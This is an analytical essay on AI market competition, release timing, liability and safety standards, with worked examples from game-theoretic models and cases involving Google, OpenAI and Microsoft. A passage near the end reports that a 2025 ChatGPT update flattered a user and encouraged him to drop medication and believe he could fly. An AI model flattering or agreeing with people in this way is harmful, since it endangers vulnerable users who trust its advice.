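Large firms can bear some risks more easily than new ones. Arrow pointed out that a corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, "acts as its own insurance company". Alphabet could survive the complete failure of a chatbot, while the same failure might bankrupt a startup with one product. The risk of bankruptcy should make the startup more careful, up to a point. But its owners can lose no more than they have invested, so a disaster that costs the public a billion dollars may cost them no more than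 one that costs fifty million. A small firm can therefore have less to lose than a large one from the worst harms.

The law can add to the difference by setting stricter rules for larger companies or models. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places greater responsibility on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. They also cite a 2023 White House order and a California bill, SB 1047, which both set stricter requirements for models trained with a lot of computing power. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. A challenger gets lighter treatment only if it is small by the measure the law uses, so thresholds in computing power would have done little for OpenAI, which had almost no share of search in 2022 but was already training some of the largest models.

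Laws that apply after launch can affect what a firm does beforehand. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) models a firm that divides its resources between innovation and responsibility before it enters a market. The split depends partly on what the regulator does once the product is on sale. A challenger that expects little inspection could therefore spend more on features and less on testing.

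### A model of entry through weaker safety

Jagadeesan and colleagues model the difference in exposure mathematically to find how much data a challenger needs to outperform an incumbent that has to be safer. Two firms train models on examples. Each input has one ideal output for performance, meaning usefulness to customers, and a different one for safety. Each firm chooses what fraction α of its examples to label with the performance output, and labels the rest with the safety output. It then fits a linear formula to the mixture by ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients so that the formula does not follow individual examples too closely.

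Performance loss is the average squared distance between the formula's output and the ideal output for performance. Safety violation is measured the same way, but against the ideal output for safety. Each firm suffers reputational damage if its safety violation exceeds its limit, τ, which is stricter for the incumbent. Each firm minimizes its performance loss within its limit, and all customers choose the product with the lower performance loss. The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of examples the challenger needs to match the incumbent.

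If the incumbent has unlimited data, its formula is a weighted average of the two ideals, with weight α on performance and 1 − α on safety. Let L be the average squared distance between the two ideals, which is also the performance loss of a firm that optimizes only for safety. The incumbent's performance loss is (1 − α)²L and its safety violation is α²L. It raises α until the violation reaches the limit τ, so α = √(τ/L). Its performance loss is therefore (√L − √τ)².

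With L = 1 and τ = 0.36, the incumbent can give performance a weight of 0.6, and its loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. More data cannot reduce this loss, because it comes from the safety examples rather than a lack of data. A challenger with no safety limit labels everything for performance, so its loss keeps falling towards zero as it collects data. After collecting a finite amount, the challenger reaches a loss of 0.16 and can enter the market.

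How much data that takes depends on how fast the loss falls. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a power law in which loss is proportional to N^−ν, where N is the number of examples and ν is a constant. For language models they take ν = 0.34 from earlier experiments, so halving the loss takes nearly eight times as much data. If one unit of data leaves a loss of 1, the challenger needs about 220 units to reach 0.16. If the incumbent's limit were looser, at 0.64, its loss would be only 0.04 and the challenger would need about 12,900 units. Tightening the incumbent's limit alone would therefore cut the data needed for entry by a factor of about 59, whatever the unit.

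Real incumbents have finite data, so the amount of data a challenger needs depends on how much the incumbent has. When the incumbent's dataset is small, the challenger's requirement grows in direct proportion to it, so ten times as much data for the incumbent means ten times as much for the challenger. In a middle range, the requirement grows as the incumbent's data raised to the power of about 0.75, and the same tenfold increase multiplies it by about 5.6. When the incumbent's dataset is larger still, the requirement stops growing.

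The exponent falls because the incumbent learns from a mixture of data that includes safety examples. With little data, both firms make errors mainly because they have seen too few examples, so the safety limit hardly matters. With more data, the incumbent has to keep its formula from fitting the safety examples too closely, which slows its learning. With still more, its loss approaches the minimum that its safety limit imposes, and further data brings almost no improvement. Jagadeesan and colleagues caution that the middle of these three ranges is fairly narrow.

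### What happens when the limits converge

A common standard would give the challenger a safety limit too. Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse this case only for limits that let both firms label at least three-quarters of their data for performance, which rules out the limit of 0.36. Suppose instead that L = 1, the incumbent has unlimited data, and its limit is 0.64. The table shows what happens as the challenger's limit approaches the incumbent's.

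| Challenger's safety limit | Challenger's loss with unlimited data | Advantage over the incumbent's loss of 0.04 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (no effective limit) | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.0175 |
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 0 |

With finite data, the challenger's loss is somewhat higher than the figure in the second column. The challenger can enter only if this excess is no larger than its advantage in the third column. As the advantage shrinks, the challenger has to get closer to the best result its own limit allows. Each halving of the advantage multiplies the data it needs by about 8 at first, and by 15 or more once the advantage is small. When the limits are equal, the challenger needs as much data as the incumbent to match it, so no finite amount is enough if the incumbent's data is unlimited.

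Equal standards therefore end this kind of undercutting, but they also make entry harder, because in the model a challenger can make up for having less data only by being less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between competition and safety. They say that applying stricter scrutiny only to dominant companies encourages entry but leads to a "race to the bottom for safety", since smaller companies can commit more violations without damaging their reputations.

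Their mathematics does not fully support that phrase. The incumbent in the model never relaxes its own safety limit, even when it loses every customer. The model therefore supports the claim that weaker safety can help a challenger win customers, but it does not show that the incumbent will respond by lowering its own safety. The model also does not include release dates. Both of its firms already have a product on sale, and the safer product is less useful, whereas Google had no chatbot on sale in 2022.

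### How far the assumptions hold

Jagadeesan and colleagues chose linear regression because it reproduces the way language models improve with data and is simple enough to analyse. That makes the direction of their results more credible than the exact exponents. They also treat data as the only obstacle to entry, but a challenger in search also needs computing power and a way to reach users. It might therefore build a better product with a small amount of data and still fail to win the market.

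The conflict between safety and performance matters more, because the whole result depends on it. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research in which training a language model to follow users' intentions made it worse at other tasks, for instance because it hedged too much. The conflict is clear when a user asks for dangerous information, since a refusal is safer but less helpful. It is much weaker when a user asks about a child's dose of Tylenol, because the correct answer is both the safest and the most useful. In the paper's model, L would then be close to zero and the incumbent would give up almost nothing. Jagadeesan and colleagues accept that if one model could serve both aims perfectly, a dominant firm with unlimited data would keep all its users despite greater scrutiny. In search, then, safety conflicts less with quality than with speed. Checking the Tylenol answer improves the product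 but takes time, and a challenger can use that time to launch.

Customers in the model do not care about safety directly, although reputational damage partly represents their reaction. Suppose they add the safety violation, with weight w, to the performance loss, and that both firms have unlimited data. With L = 1 and an incumbent limit of 0.36, a challenger that chose the mixture customers like best could beat the incumbent as long as w was below two-thirds, whereas one that ignored safety would lose whenever w was above 0.25. Above two-thirds, customers would want at least as much safety as the incumbent's limit requires, so the freedom to be less safe would give the challenger no advantage. Customers who care moderately about safety would therefore make the challenger safer without stopping it from winning with less safety than the incumbent.

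How much customers care about safety probably depends on the harm. False answers hurt the customers themselves, so w could be fairly high for accuracy. A biological weapon would mostly hurt other people, and customers have little reason to choose a product because it protects strangers. The assumption that customers ignore safety is therefore most realistic for the most serious dangers.

A challenger's freedom to take risks may also be temporary. The model covers only a newcomer's entry, not its survival, but a successful newcomer gains customers, a reputation and the attention of regulators. Jagadeesan and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. By then OpenAI had far more to lose from a bad release than it had in November 2022, although a new challenger would still have had less to lose than OpenAI.

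## Why firms release before they are ready, and how a common standard changes the choice

In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, the incumbent keeps to its safety limit even when it loses every customer. According to the pressure argument, a real incumbent would relax its limit, but would not need to if a common standard also constrained its rivals. Testing that claim requires a model in which a firm weighs what it gains by releasing before its rival against what it risks by releasing an unsafe system.

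### Early models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

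Suppose the teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If the second team stays behind, the leader's AI is worth (1 − e)s to it. These two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader cannot choose a higher safety level without tempting the second team to overtake it. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80% for a lead of 0.2 and 40% for a lead of 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others, which they call a race to the bottom.

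In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe safety as a collective action problem for AI companies. Every company would be better off if all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, so the paper asks why they don't compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. A common standard for AI would be an attempt to make AI companies bear more of that cost too.

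Neither paper works out when a company should release a system it has already built. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the first team to finish also takes the whole prize. That fits the invention of a single decisive machine better than it fits chatbots, because a rival can release its own chatbot within months.

### Two firms and two periods

*AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper by the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), models when firms choose to release an AI system. Two firms each have a system, and neither knows whether its own is safe. In the first period, each firm can either release its system or hold it back and test it. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, because an unsafe one causes harm that everyone sees in that same period. The firm then withdraws the unsafe system, and the harm stops. A firm that tests instead learns the result privately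 and decides in the second period whether to release. The test may miss the fault in an unsafe system, but it never flags a safe one as unsafe.

Money is measured in units of the profit a safe system earns in one period if its maker has the whole market. Two firms that release at the same time split the market equally. If one releases a period earlier and its system proves safe, it keeps a larger share after the other enters. Each firm's profit and its payments for any harm are proportional to its market share.

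| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---:|
| λ | Chance that a firm's system is unsafe | 0.2 |
| L | Liability: what a firm with the whole market pays if its system is unsafe | 5 |
| β | Chance that testing finds the fault in an unsafe system | 1 |
| ρ | Correlation between the firms' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
| k | Share of the market that the first firm keeps after the second arrives | 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6 |
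| δ | Weight of the second period relative to the first | 1 |

The risks are correlated because firms build their systems in similar ways, so a fault in one makes a fault in the other more likely. The values in the last column are invented. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for a real product.

### The choice when tests are perfect

If testing always finds the fault (β = 1), an early release teaches a firm nothing that it could not have learned by waiting. Its expected profit from having the whole market in the first period is

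E = (1 − λ) − λL.

Suppose E is negative, so that the firm expects to lose money by releasing before it has tested. It might still release, because a head start brings a larger share of the market later. The head start matters only if both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise the two firms do not compete in the second period. The chance that both are safe is (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ), and in that case the first firm has a share of k instead of one half. The gain from pre-emption is therefore

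P = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½).

A firm that releases early gains E + P if its rival waits. If the rival also releases early, the firm gains E/2 + P, because it has half of the market in the first period and so bears half of the expected loss. P is the same in both cases because, when the rival releases early, doing the same raises the firm's share of the later market from 1 − k to ½, which is also a difference of k − ½.

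The outcome depends on how P compares with the size of the expected loss, |E|:

- If P is greater than |E|, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does.
- If P is between |E|/2 and |E|, a firm does better by copying its rival. Both releasing early and both waiting are then stable.
- If P is less than |E|/2, each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does.

In the example, E = 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. The chance that both systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The chance is 8% that only the first firm's system is safe, 8% that only the second's is, and 12% that neither is.

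If both firms wait, each gets half the market when both systems are safe and the whole market when only its own is safe, for an expected profit of 0.72 × ½ + 0.08 = 0.44. If both release early, their expected profit in the second period is the same, but each first loses 0.1 (half of 0.2), so the total falls to 0.34. The value of k affects payoffs only when one firm releases early and the other waits.

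| First firm's later share, k | Payoff to a firm that releases alone | Payoff to a firm that waits alone | What the firms do |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.8 | 0.456 | 0.224 | Both release early |
| 0.7 | 0.384 | 0.296 | Both release early or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.368 | Both wait |

At k = 0.8, a firm whose rival waits gets 0.456 by releasing and 0.44 by waiting. If its rival releases, it gets 0.34 by releasing and 0.224 by waiting. Each firm therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both release and get 0.34 each, although both would prefer that they had waited and got 0.44 each. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, and it happens even though neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

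The temptation to get ahead is small, at 0.456 − 0.44 = 0.016. The fear of being left behind, which Choi and colleagues call FOMO (fear of missing out), is about seven times as large, at 0.34 − 0.224 = 0.116. When tests are perfect and an early release loses money, joining a rival in an early release is always more attractive than going first, because the two firms share the early loss.

That result relies on the assumption that a firm with half the market pays half the liability. The assumption is reasonable for false answers, since half as many users will get about half as many wrong doses of Tylenol. It is less reasonable for a system that helps somebody build a biological weapon, because one user may be enough. If each firm had to pay the full 5 whatever its share, a firm that joined its rival in releasing early at k = 0.8 would expect −0.16, compared with 0.224 for waiting, so only one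 firm would release early. The fear of missing out therefore explains hasty releases better when the harm grows with the number of users.

### What a binding standard changes

In this model, a pre-release requirement forbids a firm to release until it has passed the test. At k = 0.8, applying the requirement to both firms raises each one's expected profit from 0.34 to 0.44, and with perfect tests it also prevents all of the harm. Neither firm could get this result alone, because a firm that waited while its rival released would expect a profit of only 0.224, less than if both had rushed.

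A voluntary agreement to wait would be fragile at k = 0.8, because each firm could gain 0.016 by breaking it while its rival waited. A fine slightly above 0.016 would remove that gain, but a firm that expected its rival to break the agreement would still gain about 0.10 by breaking it too, even after paying the fine. An enforcer would therefore need a fine above 0.116 to make waiting the better choice whatever each firm expects its rival to do.

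Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to payoffs in the example: companies gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by not cooperating when the others do. In the example, a firm gains only a tiny amount by releasing early while the other waits, but a firm that waits alone loses about half of what it would have had if both had waited.

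Trust matters most at k = 0.7, where a firm wants to wait if its rival waits. At that level, a firm should wait as long as it thinks its rival is less than 56% likely to release early. At k = 0.77, even a 6% chance would be enough to make it release. In this middle range, credible assurance that the rival is waiting may achieve what a law would. For instance, outside inspectors could confirm that a system was still in testing, or both firms could give an auditor power over their release dates.

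*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) discusses a pledge by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits, and proposes that it take effect only once every competitor has signed. The same condition would suit a pledge to wait in this case, because a firm that signed would risk nothing if its rival refused. At k = 0.8 the pledge to wait would also need a penalty, since each firm would want to break it after both had signed.

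Information about a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, e = 1 and capability spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable anyone is and 67% if everyone does, because some teams discover that they are nearly level. However, in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) find that knowing rivals' capabilities often lowers the risk when a small lead does not settle the race. A firm that wants to reassure a competitor should therefore disclose that it is waiting, which is different from disclosing how good its system is.

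The firms' interest in a standard depends heavily on how good the tests are. If testing misses one fault in ten (β = 0.9) and the rest of the example is unchanged, waiting is less valuable because a firm may still release an unsafe system in the second period. If both wait, each expects 0.359, only slightly more than the 0.34 from releasing early. If testing misses more than about one fault in eight, both firms expect more from releasing early together than from waiting together, and neither would welcome the requirement.

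The public might still want the requirement. With β = 0.9, it would reduce expected harm by about 85%, since most unsafe systems would never be released. A standard based on mediocre tests can therefore be worth having even though firms would not agree to it among themselves. Companies are most likely to support common rules out of self-interest when the rules cover hazards they can test for well.

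### How large the first-mover advantage is

In the example, firms always release early if the first to release keeps more than about 78% of the market, and always wait if it keeps less than about 64%. Few people could say what share the first firm would keep for a new AI product precisely enough to compare it with those figures.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large advantage. Users' questions and corrections help a firm improve its system, especially on requests its engineers did not foresee, and a better system attracts more users. Users also find it harder to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. A firm whose models are good at programming can use them to build the next model faster. Frontier models are also becoming so expensive that a market can support only a few.

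The last two are stronger reasons to develop a system early than to release it early, because a firm's programmers can use a model that the public has never seen. The pressure to cut short testing of a finished product comes mainly from users' data and habits. Choi and colleagues also cite the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the benefit from data may be small when rivals can get similar data or when a system soon stops improving with more of it.

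Askell and colleagues note that a firm that releases later also has advantages: it can learn from the leader's research, knows more about what customers want and faces less uncertainty about regulation. Some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

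Bing's share of searches stayed flat after it added a chatbot, which suggests that releasing first brings a small advantage in search. One product is not conclusive evidence, and Bing also had to overcome people's habit of using Google. But the firms in the model act on what they believe about k. Schillace wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, which implies that k is close to 1. Executives who believe that will release early even if the true figure is 0.6. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, and this may be one worth correcting. If the advantage is small, better evidence about it would relieve some of the pressure to release early without any rule.

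A head start is more valuable if the firms' systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, because each firm is then more likely to face a competitor later. The effect is modest in the example. Firms always release early once k exceeds 0.81 if their risks are independent, and once k exceeds 0.75 if their risks are identical.

### When firms wait too long

Competition can also delay releases that the firms would have been better off making. If two firms' systems share the same faults, each firm can learn about its own system by watching what happens when the other releases. Both may then wait, hoping the other will release first.

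Suppose the risks are identical (ρ = 1), testing finds 85% of faults, and the first firm keeps only 55% of the market. The chance of an unsafe system is still 0.2 and the liability is still 5. Each firm expects 0.30 if both release early and about 0.26 if both wait. If only one releases early, it expects 0.24, while the firm that waits expects 0.36 because it enters only if its rival's system has proved safe. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and expect about 0.26, less than the 0.30 each would expect if both released early.

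Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry and find that it becomes more likely as the risk rises or the first-mover advantage shrinks. In their general analysis, they set L and δ to 1 and vary the rest. If there is a 60% chance that a system is unsafe, a straightforward race can occur when the first firm keeps more than 75% of the market, and insufficient entry can occur when it keeps less. If the chance is above about 73%, neither problem arises, because no firm releases early and the firms would not want to even if they decided together.

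A firm that is learning from its rival can look much like one that is yielding to competitive pressure. Krawczyk explained Bard's timing by saying that Google had been waiting for a signal that people were ready. By this account, Google let a rival release first and followed when that went well. In the model, such a firm has waited, and there is no race. But the firm in the model also tests its own product while it waits, and doesn't release it if the test finds a fault. Two of Google's reviewers recommended blocking Bard, and the company launched it as an experiment. So Google may well have learned from ChatGPT, but it does not seem to have waited until its own tests were conclusive.

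Insufficient entry is also a problem only when judged by the firms' joint profits. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to the public is large and the two periods count equally, society is best off when nobody releases early. Learning from early releases is most useful when the harm is small and the firm can stop it. The model assumes that a firm can end the damage by withdrawing an unsafe system. Microsoft was able to do something similar with Bing by capping the length of conversations, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen once it has spread.

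### Liability and the public interest

The first of two steps that Choi and colleagues recommend is to set liability at the right level. A release benefits customers as well as the firm, and a failure harms people whom the firm may never compensate. Let λ be the probability that the system is unsafe, L the firm's loss if it is, C the customers' benefit from a safe system, and D the total harm from an unsafe one, with the firm's own benefit from a safe system set to 1. Society gains from a release when (1 − λ)(1 + C) > λD, while a single firm gains when 1 − λ > λL. The two conditions are the same if L = D/(1 + C), so a firm that receives half of the benefit should pay for half of the harm.

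Suppose customers gain as much as the firm earns, so C = 1, and an unsafe system causes harm of 10. The right liability is then 5, as in the example, but at k = 0.8 both firms still release early. The right liability aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but it does not stop each firm from trying to get ahead of the other.

The second step is to remove the race itself. A pre-release requirement would then raise each firm's expected profit by 0.1. Customers would lose 0.8 because they would wait a period for a safe product. Other people would avoid 1.0 of uncompensated harm. The net gain to society would be 0.4.

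The same requirement would be a mistake if the harm were smaller. If an unsafe system did harm of 6 and firms still had to pay 5, both firms would profit from waiting, as before, but society would lose 0.4 because customers would lose more from the delay than everyone else would gain. Companies' support for a standard therefore doesn't prove that it serves the public. Askell and colleagues make a related point about price wars, which are also collective action problems for companies. Customers benefit when companies fail to cooperate on prices, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such cooperation.

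Raising liability further could also end the race. At k = 0.8, waiting becomes a stable outcome once L exceeds 5.08, and once L exceeds 6.16 it is the better choice whatever the rival does. For moderate harms, higher liability may be simpler than approving every release in advance. It does not work for harms too large for the firm to ever pay for, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason.

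Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Customers would then have a cheap alternative to the first firm's product. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, which conflicts with the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system. They further propose giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike and fail together less often. Correlation had only a small effect in the example, so this probably would not do much to slow a race, whatever its other merits.

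They doubt that governments can change these conditions much, especially when fear of missing out drives the releases. In that case, they think direct regulation based on a risk assessment may be justified, and cite the European Union's AI Act. They expect competition between countries to make such rules hard to adopt, and think avoiding a global race may require the United States and China to cooperate.

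### An incumbent facing a challenger

The two firms in the model are identical, but the pressure argument is about one firm with a business to protect and one without. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real companies treat safety differently, and they also leave out how much a firm spends on it. A few changes to the example show how an existing business affects the result.

Suppose one firm is an incumbent that earns an extra 0.05 from its old product in the first period, but only if nobody releases an AI system, and let k be 0.8. If the challenger waits, the incumbent gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.456 by releasing, so it waits. If the challenger releases, the incumbent loses the old profit either way and gets 0.34 by releasing and 0.224 by waiting, so it releases. The incumbent therefore holds its system back until it expects a challenger to release. The result is the same for any old profit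 above 0.016. This pattern resembles Google's handling of LaMDA before and after ChatGPT's release.

Requiring both firms to wait would be worth 0.15 to this incumbent and 0.10 to the challenger. But if the challenger's liability for a failure were 3 instead of 5, it would expect to make money from an early release even without a head start. It would have 0.54 if both firms released early and 0.44 if both waited, so a common standard would leave it 0.10 worse off. The race would no longer be a collective action problem, because the challenger would prefer it to both firms waiting.

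Askell and colleagues hope that companies can cooperate on safety because all of them would gain, as they would in the symmetric example. But the pressure argument starts from the claim that a challenger has less to lose than an incumbent. The larger that difference is, the less reason the challenger has to accept a standard voluntarily, and the more the standard depends on a government that can impose it.

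An incumbent may also have so much to lose that it waits even when its rival releases. At k = 0.8, this happens when its liability is above 6.16, because its half of the expected loss is then greater than the value of keeping up. Reputational damage has the same effect as liability if it is also proportional to market share. Dean's warning that a mistake would hurt Google more than a startup is therefore a reason to expect Google to be more cautious both before and after it comes under competitive pressure. The third step of the argument holds only if the incumbent has enough at stake to wait when it is alone, but not so much that it would rather lose customers than take the risk.

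Competitive pressure also depends on how close the rivals are. AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe has described it as the amount by which extra effort changes a competitor's chance of winning. The pressure is strongest when two firms are level. When a firm is far ahead or far behind, the pressure is weak because extra effort changes its chance of winning very little. Askell and colleagues note that a firm with a large lead has less incentive to give up safety for speed, although they also cite research in which a monopolist outspends its rivals to keep them from sharing its market.

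In 2022 Google was far ahead in search but roughly level with OpenAI in the underlying technology, so this reasoning alone does not show how much pressure Google was under. That depends largely on how many customers a late incumbent could win back. Google could show its chatbot to people who already used its search page every day, an advantage that the second firm in the model lacks. If the challenger in the example could keep only 60% of the market after the incumbent arrived, the incumbent would have 0.368 by waiting and 0.34 by releasing early, so it would do better to finish its tests.

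## The view that Google was free to wait

An incumbent that can win its customers back later has time to finish its tests. Some critics of large technology companies think Google was in an even safer position in 2022, because its customers would have stayed whatever it did. They think it released faulty AI because it had too few competitors, so the argument that competition pushed it to release early is backwards. People who favour early release reject that argument for a different reason. They think releasing a system is a good way to find its faults, so even a company with no rivals has a motive to release early.

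### Too big to care

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, used the phrase "too-big-to-care" on a television show in April 2024. Legal Dive reported that she said a company shows monopoly power when it can harm its customers, suppliers or workers and get away with it, because "they know you're stuck". Her example was Amazon, which she accused of filling its search results with advertisements that its executives knew were unhelpful. In a speech the month before, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she made a similar point about Boeing, which bought its last American rival in commercial aircraft in 1997. She said that firms with little competition have "limited incentive to improve their products".

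Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, applied the phrase to Google's AI Overviews in August 2024, after the feature had recommended putting glue on pizza. He wrote in a commentary published in the Taipei Times that Google, with about 90% of web search, could release an unreliable or unsafe product "without fear of losing customers to rivals". He thought the same of Meta, which had given millions of Instagram and Facebook users AI agents that invented facts.

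Google's position in search fits this description well. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. His remedies decision, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), recounts how Google paid billions of dollars over more than a decade to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Anyone who dislikes an AI Overview has to find another search engine. If bad summaries had permanently driven away one user in a thousand, Google would have lost about nine hours' worth of search revenue a year.

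But Google also dominated search in 2021, when it was keeping LaMDA from the public. Its market power can explain why a bad release would do it so little harm, but not why it changed its policy in December 2022, because that power had hardly changed. A firm without rivals may be careless about quality, but it also has little reason to hurry. Khan's speech itself gives the example of Kodak, which did not rush to market the portable digital camera that one of its engineers invented in the 1970s, partly to protect its existing sales.

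Von Thun partly answers this. He thinks the technology giants mostly stay out of one another's markets, and notes that Microsoft's contest with Google in search barely changed their market shares. But they do compete for investors' approval, and none of them wants to look slow in AI. Such a company hurries to satisfy its shareholders, and can do so because its customers can't easily leave. That would explain the change of policy, though it means the company is still under competitive pressure, through the stock market. If investors judge Google against OpenAI and Microsoft, a common standard would relieve this pressure too, since no company would look slow for obeying a rule that slowed them all.

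Users also seem less locked in than the argument requires. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Rewriting the Rules* reported in June 2026 that downloads of DuckDuckGo, a much smaller search engine, were rising by as much as 40% a week, and that it had begun offering search without AI features. Lily Ray, a search specialist at a marketing firm, said that if Google goes "too far with AI, they're going to lose their users". Microsoft delayed Recall when users complained about it, even though they have few easy alternatives to Windows.

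Even if Google did care too little, more competition might not help. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that competition makes matters worse when companies profit from something that harms their users. Its main example is advertising based on tracking people's behaviour. It cites a UK competition authority figure that companies earn around 70% less without such advertising. Each company therefore has to track people if its rivals do, and every new rival adds to the tracking.

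That article is about privacy and manipulation, but its reasoning also applies to early release. More rivals should make search answers more accurate, because people notice wrong answers and dislike them. In the 2024 ruling against Google, the court said that Google and Microsoft adding generative AI to search was "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing quality". More rivals would do much less to protect people outside the market whom a dangerous model might harm.

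Von Thun and the Institute both conclude by calling for binding rules, and von Thun says that slightly more competition among the giants would not be enough. The "too big to care" view is therefore about as strong a case for a safety standard as the pressure argument, but the two differ on who would support that standard. A company that rushes only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that lets it wait, whereas a company that doesn't care will see the same rule as a burden and lobby against it.

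### What a company learns by releasing

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and corrects problems in later versions. Microsoft defended its Bing chatbot on similar grounds.

This approach has an advantage when faults are rare. If one answer in a million is dangerous, testers who try 100,000 questions have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000). At full volume, Google would give 8,500 of them on the first day. Testers also fail to think of some questions the public will ask, as Google found with AI Overviews after a year of trials.

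OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter people and agree with them. The Institute for New Economic Thinking describes conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged a man to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine, and told him that he could fly from a 19-storey building if he truly believed it. OpenAI called this kind of behaviour a "blind spot". It had not fully recognised how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. A test plan from then could easily have missed the problem, although a company can test for flattery without knowing what people will ask about.

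Most of this learning does not require a full release. If Google gave AI answers to only 1% of searches, the same fault would produce 85 dangerous answers a day, which is probably enough for somebody to notice. If Google then took a week to find and correct the fault, the limited release would have produced about 600 dangerous answers and the full one about 60,000, and the company would have learned roughly the same thing from either. A company that releases in order to learn should therefore start small and expand once serious faults stop appearing. A company that fears losing customers will want everybody to have the product at once, and Microsoft's plan to admit millions of people to Bing's chatbot within weeks looks more like this approach.

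Releasing a product to learn from its mistakes works well when the mistake is an absurd answer about pizza, because users post screenshots and Google can fix the answer before anybody is badly hurt. But if a wrong answer leads a parent to give a child the wrong dose of Tylenol, Google can't undo the injury by correcting the answer, and the parent may never realize that the answer caused it.

The argument fails for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The person who gets that help has no reason to report it. If only one answer in a trillion gave such help, 8.5 billion answers a day would still produce one such answer about every four months, and the company might first learn of the fault from an attack. The company has to test for that ability before release, for example by asking biologists to try to get dangerous instructions out of the model.

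When a company can correct the harms, though, waiting not only loses revenue but also keeps anyone from finding the faults that only appear in use. Competitors would learn from a release too, so firms in the model by Choi and colleagues can wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival. A rule that banned even small, closely watched releases of a search chatbot might therefore make search less safe in the long run.

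### Whether chatbots have taken Google's searches

Google's share of search has barely moved, so it does not clearly disprove the critics' claim that Google had nothing to fear from ChatGPT. Entrepreneur, citing the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter, put the share at about 90% in June 2026. The American Action Forum's *AI-driven Search* put it above 90% a year earlier, down 2% from the year before.

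These figures compare Google with other search engines. The American Action Forum treats AI search as a separate market and estimated that ChatGPT had 80.1% of it in May 2025 and Google 5.6%. When somebody asks ChatGPT a question instead of searching Google, the total number of searches falls but Google's share stays about the same, so Google could in principle keep a 90% share even as the market disappeared.

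The market has not disappeared so far. Stan reports that Google searches reached a record number in the first quarter of 2026. Pichai said that the rapid growth in searches in the third quarter included commercial queries, the kind that advertisers pay for (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). Google's annual search revenue rose from a little over $160 billion when ChatGPT appeared to $224.5 billion in 2025, an increase of nearly 40%.

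Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) uses Alphabet's filing to break down the slower revenue growth of the third quarter of 2026. Paid clicks were 8% higher than a year before, and the price of a click was 4% higher. Clicks had risen by 11% over the first nine months of the year, so their growth was slowing. Alphabet's net income fell by 24% in the same quarter, but this is not clear evidence of damage from competitors, because operating income rose by 30% and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes most of the fall to losses on investments.

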